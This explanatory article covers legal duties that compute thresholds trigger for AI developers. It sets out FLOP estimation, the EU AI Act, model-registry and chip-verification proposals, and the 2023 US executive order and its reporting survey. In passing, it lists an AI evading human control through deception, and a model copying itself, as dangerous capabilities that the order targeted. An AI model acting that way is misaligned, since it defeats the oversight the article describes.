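# Notification and registration duties triggered by AI training compute

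## What a notification duty is and how computing power is counted

Notification and registration duties triggered by AI training compute legally require a company to tell a public authority about an AI model, or about the machines that could train one, once the computing power passes a fixed amount. The United States adopted such a rule by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union has applied one since August 2025, and California and New York have included computing power thresholds in their laws on the most capable models.

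These rules exist because a government cannot see a large training run. A developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model, may keep thousands of chips busy for months inside a data centre, and an outsider cannot tell from the building whether they are training a new model or serving an old one to customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that even a regulator who knows where the large stocks of AI chips are, and who owns them, has limited knowledge of how they are used. Outside China, most data centres able to train large models belong to a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the owner of the machines is often not the developer. In practice, a government hears of a run before the model's release only if the developer or the cloud company reports it.

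### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, that a computer performs on numbers with a fractional part. The US *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) also counted operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the rule by switching number formats.

An AI model consists largely of numeric values called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. It differs from the speed of a chip or cluster, measured in operations per second (OP/s), just as distance differs from speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that rate amounts to about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP).

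A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a computing speed, above which a legal duty begins. The US order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which are sets of AI chips joined by a fast network to train one model together.

For a dense language model, one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

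training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Its worked examples also show that repeated data counts each time: it treats 61 billion tokens, read 164 times over, as about 10 trillion.

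Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because Meta published both numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the figure that Meta itself reports. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would take some 200,000 weeks, or almost 3,900 years, to perform that many operations, which is why runs of this size have needed clusters.

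A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware used. The European Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of one chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. In one of its examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is roughly 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the uncertain input, and under the Commission's guidelines the provider (the EU's word for the company that places a model on the market) may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change which thresholds the Llama model crosses, since both ends of the range fall between the EU and US thresholds. But a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the EU threshold.

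The choice of what to count can matter more than the counting method. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters, as is common practice. On that basis, a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, has a tenth of the training compute of a model that uses all 400 billion for each token and is trained on the same data.

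Researchers and regulators agree less on whether to count computing done after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only that main run, called pre-training. They found that later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, and each round would require a new measurement. Under EU law, the European Commission counts fine-tuning and the operations used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but not testing or failed experiments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model* that California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so the case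 for counting pre-training alone is probably weaker now.

### What a threshold can require

Crossing a threshold can have four quite different consequences for a company.

The lightest duty is a one-time notification. The company tells the authority that a model has crossed the compute threshold, or will cross it, and does not have to notify again unless the facts change. *Article 52* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, allows two weeks for this. The European Commission's accompanying guidelines ask for the estimated training compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. A developer that budgets its computing will already have both.

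A registration duty lasts longer, because the company must appear in a list that an authority holds and correct its entry when something changes. The burden depends on what the entry must contain. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for such a list, would require the training compute in FLOP but warns against demanding detailed information about training data. Developers regard their data as a competitive advantage and could resist such a demand strongly enough to delay or block the registry. The authority may also have to do some of the work. Under Article 52, the provider notifies the Commission, which must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, the EU's legal class for the most capable general-purpose models.

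Periodic reports go further because the company must report repeatedly. The US order called for information "on an ongoing basis" about current and planned training, who held a model's weights (its trained parameters), and how those weights were protected against theft. It also called for red-team results, which are findings from tests in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. For each report, the company has to collect this information from its training, security and testing teams, and some of it is far more sensitive than a single number.

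Safety duties require the company to do something about risk. In the EU, the threshold that triggers the duty to notify also triggers duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists both notification and safety measures among such a provider's obligations. Crossing the US order's thresholds triggered only a duty to inform the government, with no duty to make the model safer.

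The distinction is clearer in law than in practice. The US order did not require companies to run red-team tests or protect their model weights, but it did require them to report whatever they had done on both. Heim and Koessler expected this to push companies strongly towards taking such measures, since reporting none would look irresponsible. A reporting duty can also be a first step towards stricter regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with requirements to notify the government before a large training run, describe security measures, report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. It then discusses how these might grow into a full regime in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems. People who oppose licensing therefore have a reason to oppose notification duties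 too, however small the burden of notifying.

### Why compute

Legislators could have tied these duties to a model's test scores, its number of users or its developer's revenue. The main advantage of compute for early notice is that developers can estimate it before training, from the planned size of the model and amount of training data. A model can't be tested until it exists, and it has no users until its release. Heim and Koessler add that leading runs take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies already have good reason to estimate compute carefully for their own budgets.

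The expense of large training runs also keeps small organisations out of scope without any special exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, which they call optimistic. These figures cover the computing for the final run but not salaries or earlier experiments. Few university groups or start-ups can pay that much. However, the computing that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold will reach smaller and smaller companies.

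*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. If that is right, an authority would currently receive at most a few dozen notices a year and could read each one carefully.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might adjust a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it less capable in general, but cutting the training compute while using the same methods does make the model weaker. Outsiders can also partly check how much compute was used. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without looking at the customer's data or model design. Reports on the clusters themselves would help with these checks, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicted that the US rule would show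 the government the most significant computing infrastructure in the country.

That kind of check relies on large training runs happening in large facilities. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods could let a developer do a frontier-scale run on scattered hardware. It recommends pairing rules on models with registration of clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory, so that regulators also know about smaller sites.

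The main weakness of compute as a threshold measure is that it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. With better training methods, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept this and adjust the duties to fit. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is as a proxy for risk, the less burdensome and final its requirements should be. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for testing, and let the test results determine which precautions a company has to take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute much the same role, applying it before thresholds based on capabilities and on estimates of risk. This is the best theoretical argument for a trigger that only requires reporting. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has filled in an unnecessary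 form rather than spent months on unnecessary mitigation. But reporting a dangerous model makes it safer only if somebody at the authority reads the report and has the power to act.

So a good deal depends on whether authorities learned anything from the notices and reports that they could not have found in company publications or the press. The other open question is whether a duty only to report is more likely to survive politically than a duty to act safely. Of the two best-known cases, the US order, which required only reports, lasted less than fifteen months, while the EU's combination of notice and safety duties was still in force in the autumn of 2026. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a duty only to report costs less and leaves the decisions with the developer. But the two cases are hard to compare, because a new president can revoke an executive order on his first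 day in office and nobody can do that to an EU regulation.

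## Early proposals for registries of models and computing clusters, 2021 to 2024

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI development themselves, using research papers, scores on public tests and trials of products already on sale. Companies would not have to report anything, and officials would have no privileged access to company information, so they would see what an ordinary customer could see. One of the paper's examples was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that accuracy differed considerably between demographic groups.

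Computing power was one of several signals in this scheme. Whittlestone and Clark noted that, for language models, the compute used in development is directly related to how much good or harm the model might do. A government that tracked where large amounts of compute were in use could therefore learn early which companies were likely to produce highly capable systems. Officials would estimate compute from the papers, which works only if developers publish enough detail. That was in doubt two years later, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) complained in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose.

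### A duty on developers

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed requiring developers of large models to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would report in confidence to a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, but would keep the model and the data files themselves. The threshold would combine capabilities with size, measured in parameters or training compute, and would be near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The proposal set no filing date, but deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so in practice a company would have to register before release.

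The ban on using unregistered models would give this registry most of its force, because customers as well as developers would have to obey it. Hadfield and colleagues presented the scheme as light, with no other substantive requirements for the time being, and contrasted it with the draft EU law, which would have put details of models in a public database. But the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure was removal from the registry, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. The agency could therefore take a product off the market, which makes the scheme closer to a licence than the word "registration" suggests, even if faulty disclosure is the only ground for removal.

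They also expected most well-meaning developers to comply, so companies that avoided so small a requirement would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. This argument depends on the authority being able to detect companies that have not registered. If a developer trains a model in secret and uses it only in-house, the authority cannot tell from the registry that a model is missing. Under other proposals from 2023, that evidence would come from the computing hardware.

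### Evidence from chips and cloud companies

In Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the owner of the chips does the reporting. The recipient, called the verifier, could be a national regulator or an international body checking that countries keep to a treaty. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model held in its memory and records a hash, a short code computed from the data that does not reveal it.
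2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and sends the verifier hashes of that transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training to check that the transcript really leads to the recorded copy.

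Shavit proposed that an international consortium track each chip from the factory to its final owner and keep a directory of who owns which chips. Owners would help update the directory when they resold or lost chips. He thought this might be fairly straightforward because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023.

The number of inspections depends on *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. If inspectors check *n* chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. To catch it with probability *p* they therefore need

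*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

A run of about 10^25 FLOP spread over a year needs at least 314 H100 chips working at full speed. That is about 0.3% of the stock of an owner with 100,000 chips. Shavit assumed that each chip makes a record every ten days on average, which gives a chip in the run a 95% chance of holding at least one record from the past month. So *q* is still about 0.3%, and a 90% chance of detecting the run takes roughly 770 inspections a year. An owner with 1,000 chips would need only seven, because the same run would occupy almost a third of its stock.

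Shavit estimated that ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 active inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Shavit also notes that a record made before the run passes the threshold proves nothing, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach about twice the threshold. A verifier can correct for this by setting the threshold at half the amount of compute it wants to detect.

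The rest of Shavit's design is less certain than the arithmetic. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to prove that a training transcript was genuine, and Shavit left this as an open problem. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. The built-in software also can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modeling and other scientific work that runs on the same chips, so some chips would need an exemption. His paper is most useful here as an estimate of what it would take to check a developer's report.

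Other proposals relied on the companies that run data centres. CNAS (2023), a Washington security policy think tank, urged the federal government to track data centres able to train frontier models efficiently. It also called for minimum cybersecurity standards at those sites and identity checks on customers using large amounts of computing.

Banks must establish who their clients are under "know your customer" rules. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending this practice to compute providers, which are mostly cloud companies that rent out AI chips. A provider would verify a customer's identity before giving access to large amounts of computing, keep records, and report to the Commerce Department any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The threshold would be a total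 number of operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they already bill.

Egan and Heim were thinking partly of export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could still rent them through the cloud, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals to customers in China. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a ban, because a cloud provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. The US government later proposed its own know-your-customer rules.

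The scheme has two gaps. A customer could spread one project over several providers and stay below the threshold with each, so Egan and Heim asked for cooperation between providers and for guidance on what antitrust law lets them share. A company that trains on its own chips also has no provider to report it, which matters because some of the largest owners of AI chips train leading models. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might monitor and record their own use, but left this for further research.

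### A full design for a model registry

Hadfield returned to the idea in 2024 in *AI Model Registries*, written with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng, again in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The 2023 article had a few paragraphs on how a registry might work, but the new paper went through each field of the form, gave example thresholds and proposed tolerances for error.

A developer would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

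- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active in use;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or had been shown to make dangerous work in that field easier. The fields were nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself.

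These figures were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released later that year, would also have stayed below the first three. The data condition mainly affects small models with very long training. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10^14 tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, around a twentieth of the general compute threshold, but would still have to register. The fourth condition could apply most widely. According to Shavit, training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 had already used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so even a general model trained with that much compute would qualify if someone showed that it made cyberattacks easier.

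The entry itself would contain the following information.

| Field | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Company and status | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact; whether and when the model was deployed |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
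| Training compute | Operations for the first training run and all later training, accurate to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list |
| Architecture | General type of model, number and types of layers, notable departures from standard designs |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters used, and the name of any cloud provider |
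| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests already carried out, including red-team results |
| Use and monitoring | Purpose in plain language, what the developer monitors after release, and what triggers a response |

The proposal deliberately omits some requirements. Developers would not have to name their data sources, give the data's copyright status, reveal a model's exact configuration, or say where their data centres are. They also would not have to run any additional tests, because the authors considered the science of evaluating AI too immature for compulsory standards.

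Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, including through their own service. Earlier filing would give officials more time, but the authors thought the information would be less reliable, since a developer cannot report test results or the compute used for fine-tuning before testing or fine-tuning the model. It would also burden companies with forms for experimental models they never release. Waiting until deployment, however, gives up the early notice that a compute threshold makes possible. The authors acknowledged that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it during testing, and they wanted governments to gain insight into development in the long term.

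Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports, which the authors thought would put constant pressure on companies and reveal little more than twice-yearly updates. Developers could register similar models together as a "family", with an entry describing its most capable members. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by a set margin, such as 20%, or performed that much better on a test of a dangerous capability. Any model deployed more than two years after a family's first registration would have to be registered under a new family.

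Developers would be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, the proposal would apply the strictest requirement triggered by any model in a family to all the others. It would still be hard to decide what counts as a new model, and a list of developers would avoid much of that difficulty. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. New York's law also requires developers to register.

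To enforce registration, the 2024 proposal, like the 2023 article, put pressure on customers. Anyone using a model large enough to qualify would have to check that it was registered. A public search page would show whether it was, but the rest of the entry would stay confidential. Developers could also display a certificate, much as secure websites do. The proposal predicted that this would work mainly between businesses. A phone maker or search company that faced a fine for using an unregistered model would demand a guarantee from its supplier, which would spare the government much of the policing.

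Developers that failed to register would also pay a daily fine or a percentage of their annual turnover. The precedents cited include Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009, about 4.6% of turnover, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for cheating on emissions tests. Both offences were more serious than a paperwork error. The cases show that large fines are possible, but not that a court or legislature would accept one for late registration.

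### Registries in other industries

Much of the case for an AI registry rests on the claim that comparable industries already have one. The closest parallel to a compute threshold is probably in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which requires companies to register a substance if they make or import more than one tonne of it a year. Weight, like compute, is easy to measure but only a crude guide to danger. Companies must also submit much more information under REACH than they would under the proposed AI registry, including toxicological data and instructions for safe use.

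The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires different information for different products. A food facility gives little more than its name, address, contact details and food categories, while a medical device manufacturer must list its devices and what it does with each one. Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the federal government which ones they hold and who has access. Officials inspect these laboratories and run background checks on key staff.

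These examples support a narrower conclusion than the 2024 proposal draws. They show that registration is ordinary, that companies can tolerate it and that governments can keep some commercial details confidential. But most of the stricter registries operate alongside other powers. The FDA approves drugs before sale, nuclear regulators inspect manufacturers, and some chemicals need special authorisation under REACH. The 2024 proposal would leave out licences and mandatory standards, and it mentions audits of AI companies only as something a registry could make possible later. An official who doubted a reported compute figure would have fewer ways to check it than an inspector at a pathogen laboratory has.

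Registering an AI model just before release is late compared with what other industries tend to require. Drug developers must file before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before manufacturing begins. In nuclear power, the duty starts at the design stage.

### China's filing system

China has a working national registry with no compute threshold. According to *AI Model Registries*, the government announced the system in its 2021 rules on algorithmic recommendation (software that selects what users see) and extended it in further rules in 2022 and 2023. The registry now covers algorithms that generate new content and those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten days of making such an algorithm public, the provider must file basic information, including the provider's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm, and a self-assessment report.

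The Chinese government wants to manage the influence of these services on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so the duty to file depends on what a service does and who might see it. A small company with a cheap chatbot can be required to file, while a developer that trained a very large model and kept it in-house would have no public service to file. From these fields alone, the authority would learn who is responsible for a public service and how that company assesses it, but not how much compute went into the model or whether another training run was under way.

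The Chinese system shows that a government can make AI companies register nationwide. It is much weaker evidence that a compute threshold would give officials useful warning, because companies file after release and provide different information than they would in a compute-based filing.

### Objections and replies

The most concrete objection is that an entry could help a competitor copy a model or a criminal misuse it, and a central registry would gather such information about every leading developer in one place. The 2024 proposal responds by keeping entries confidential, requiring strict security and keeping the form short. It acknowledges that governments sometimes protect sensitive material badly, citing the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, and a break-in by three peace activists at a site holding 100 tonnes of enriched uranium.

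Because of that experience, they left out the location of data centres. They were less cautious about test results. Their example of what to submit includes successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which would be among the most useful information a thief could find in the registry. A registry limited to compute, size and a contact address would be much safer to hold, but it would give officials less information about danger.

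Another objection is that the government might collect the entries and do nothing with them. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that a measurement office could fail if it was not connected to policymakers, and they advised starting with small projects that a particular department clearly needed. The 2024 paper responds that a government agency should run the registry itself, so that its staff acquire technical skills and work closely with those writing the rules. It also points to immediate uses, such as knowing whom to call in an emergency. Most of the larger benefits it lists, however, depend on later laws that would use the registry's information.

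One objection is that registration is a first step towards licensing. The 2024 paper denies that its registry is meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. It argues that better information would let governments intervene earlier and more lightly, and would show whether new rules were needed. Yet the same passage lists licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the measures a registry could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues had been more direct in 2023, calling registration an important foundation for licensing wherever policymakers and the public saw a need for it. The registry proposed in 2024 requires no licence, but a later legislature could use it to introduce licensing.

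## The US executive order of October 2023 and the survey that followed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to start collecting reports from AI companies within 90 days. Most of the registries proposed that year would have needed new legislation, but the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the government require information from industry for national defence.

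### What section 4.2 required

The main duty, in section 4.2(a)(i), fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined such a model as one trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (predicting one part of the data from another, without human labels). The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent met the definition even if safeguards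 made the public version refuse to do so.

The order covered "potential" models and companies that had only shown an intent to build them, but it did not define "demonstrating an intent". A company that had reserved the chips for a run would surely have qualified, but it was unclear whether one whose researchers had only drafted a plan would have. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handled the reports, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) under which it would have asked companies about activities planned for the next six months.

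A company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers, and how it guarded the finished weights. It also had to report red-team results, following guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had until late July 2024 to write. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had already run in four areas: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, attempting to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Section 4.2(a)(ii) put a separate duty on the owners of large computing clusters.

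Under section 4.2(b), the Secretary of Commerce had to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, two interim thresholds applied to models:

- more than 10^26 operations for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins.

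The order did not explain the thousandfold difference. A likely reason is that a small specialised model could be useful to someone designing a pathogen. The lower figure also brought in university groups, many of which could afford the roughly $70,000 that 10^23 operations cost at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. A model trained on protein sequences fits the order's own definition badly, since such sequences are not really "broad data", but the interim rule still covered it.

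The interim rule's wording also caused difficulty, because it applied to any model that "was trained" with more than the stated amount of computing, while section 4.2(a) called for companies to report their plans. BIS observed in September 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule, read literally, would have covered almost nothing. BIS took the broader reading and asked about planned training runs. At first, therefore, the general threshold could give officials far more information about what companies intended to train than about models already in public use.

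Commerce made little progress on its duty to revise the thresholds while the order was in force. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order's implementation, recorded no progress on that clause in its last update, in June 2024. Three months later, BIS proposed to keep the general threshold and cover biological models in a separate survey. It expected the number of companies covered to grow as the technology spread, but noted that later updates to the thresholds might limit that growth.

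The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of US cloud companies. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which a cloud company would report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These clauses relied on the president's emergency economic powers. Cloud companies had no duty to report under them until the department finalized the rules.

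### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

An executive order directs government departments, so Commerce needed a power from Congress to bind private companies. It relied on section 705 of the DPA, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code. This section lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The government must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. Presidents have delegated the power to Commerce, which has passed it on to BIS.

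A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a frontier model, so the other sanctions matter more. Under its survey rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena a company that does not answer, and then ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who disobeys the court risks punishment for contempt.

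The same rules require a recipient to answer completely by the deadline and to give details, not just totals, where BIS asks for them. A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse withholding information. BIS may exempt an organisation that has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. The second exemption makes more sense for a small parts supplier than for an AI start-up, which can raise enough money for a very large training run within months of its founding.

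Section 705(d) protects information from disclosure if the president deems it confidential or a company asks the government to keep it so. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, even without a request. Only the Under Secretary for Industry and Security may release an answer, and only after deciding that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully discloses an answer without that decision faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that wilfully refuses to reply.

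BIS made its case for using the act on AI in the September 2024 proposal. It argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI models and would need the most capable ones to stay competitive with other countries. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many US companies were building such models and whether the defence industry could obtain them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable them. BIS justified asking for red-team results by arguing that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used these models themselves, for example to develop weapons.

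Critics thought this stretched the law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, objected that disclosure requirements had little to do with the act's traditional aims, such as raising production and stockpiling goods. A lawmaker opening a U.S. House hearing complained that Congress had not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and asked what test results had to do with defence production. Representative Jay Obernolte put a similar question to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in June 2024. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the requirement, reported in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that she replied with other examples of the act's use, such as semiconductors.

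The objection is weaker against section 705 than against the act as a whole, because section 705 is meant for gathering information. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler* (2024), the assistant secretary responsible for the AI survey told a House subcommittee that Commerce had carried out more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys in 38 years, on subjects from footwear to satellite imagery. Some had led to changes in law. A 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics in military equipment led to Senate hearings and then to new rules on how the government buys and tests components.

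Those studies ended, but the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". It is less clear whether permanent reporting by a handful of companies still counts as a study of an industry. Commerce first used a single questionnaire, which was much easier to defend. Rozman-Kendler told the subcommittee that the power would expire unless Congress renewed it before September 30, 2025.

### The survey of January 2024

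On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that the government had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo announced it at a public event the same day. According to Stanford HAI's tracker, she said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data for review.

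Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) declared all of the order's 90-day tasks complete. It said that Commerce had used the DPA to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on safety tests, and that companies now also had to report large clusters. The fact sheet did not mention a survey. Only in September did Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, conclude that the White House had apparently meant one.

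Both announcements made the scheme sound more permanent than it was. A questionnaire sent out in January can cover a company's current and planned training, but it doesn't by itself oblige the company to report again when it starts another model in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed either new surveys or a standing rule to require later reports, and it did not propose a rule until September. By then, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) was calling the January questionnaire a "pilot survey". Stanford HAI had rated the requirement "in progress" instead of implemented, partly because it called for continuing collection and partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

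The survey also differed from the registry proposals, under which a developer would measure its own model against a threshold and come forward if the model was large enough. BIS chose the survey's recipients, and a company had to answer once it received the letter. A recipient therefore could not stay silent by claiming to have underestimated its training compute, and companies did not have to guess whether a vague plan amounted to "intent".

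BIS could write only to companies it already knew about. This limitation probably mattered little for the largest language models in January 2024, when few companies could pay for runs near 10^26 operations and most of those were well known. It would matter much more for biological models costing $70,000, because BIS might not know who was developing them.

In May, Rozman-Kendler said in general terms that BIS had asked US developers how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure. She called this a survey of AI developers and computing cluster providers, and listed it among projects still under way. Commerce planned to use the answers to develop safety and security standards for frontier models, which is a different purpose from measuring what the defence industry can buy. She expected the standards to make the public and the government more comfortable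 with adopting AI.

### What became public

BIS confirmed in September 2024 that it had collected from companies the kinds of information the order required. The following month, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* added that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned. Neither document gives the number of companies that received or answered the survey, or describes anything officials found in the answers.

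The closest BIS came to giving a number was its estimate that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. This is not a count of survey recipients, since companies could also be surveyed because of what they were planning. The estimate is strikingly vague given that BIS had been gathering data from the leading developers for more than seven months. BIS also stated that virtually no model in use had reached the general threshold, citing a public list of large models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Outsiders could learn nothing about training compute from the proposal that was not already available from Epoch AI. Officials may have known more and kept to public sources to protect the companies' answers.

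The survey's influence on later policy is just as hard to trace. It clearly served as a trial for the quarterly reports proposed in September. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only additions and changes. But BIS justified those reports with general arguments about defence and cited no findings from the survey, even anonymously. In its anniversary statement, the Commerce Department also mentioned voluntary guidance on AI risks and government tests of a new model before its release, but it did not link either to the companies' answers. The tests came from voluntary agreements with two developers, which gave the government another way to learn about their models.

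Confidentiality explains much of this silence. Officials may not repeat what a company wrote, and a former official who did so in an interview would risk prosecution. Survey answers are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Strategic Materials Survey*, which covers several older surveys. As a result, nobody outside the government can check whether the answers were complete, whether BIS had the staff to understand them, or whether they contained anything the companies had not already published.

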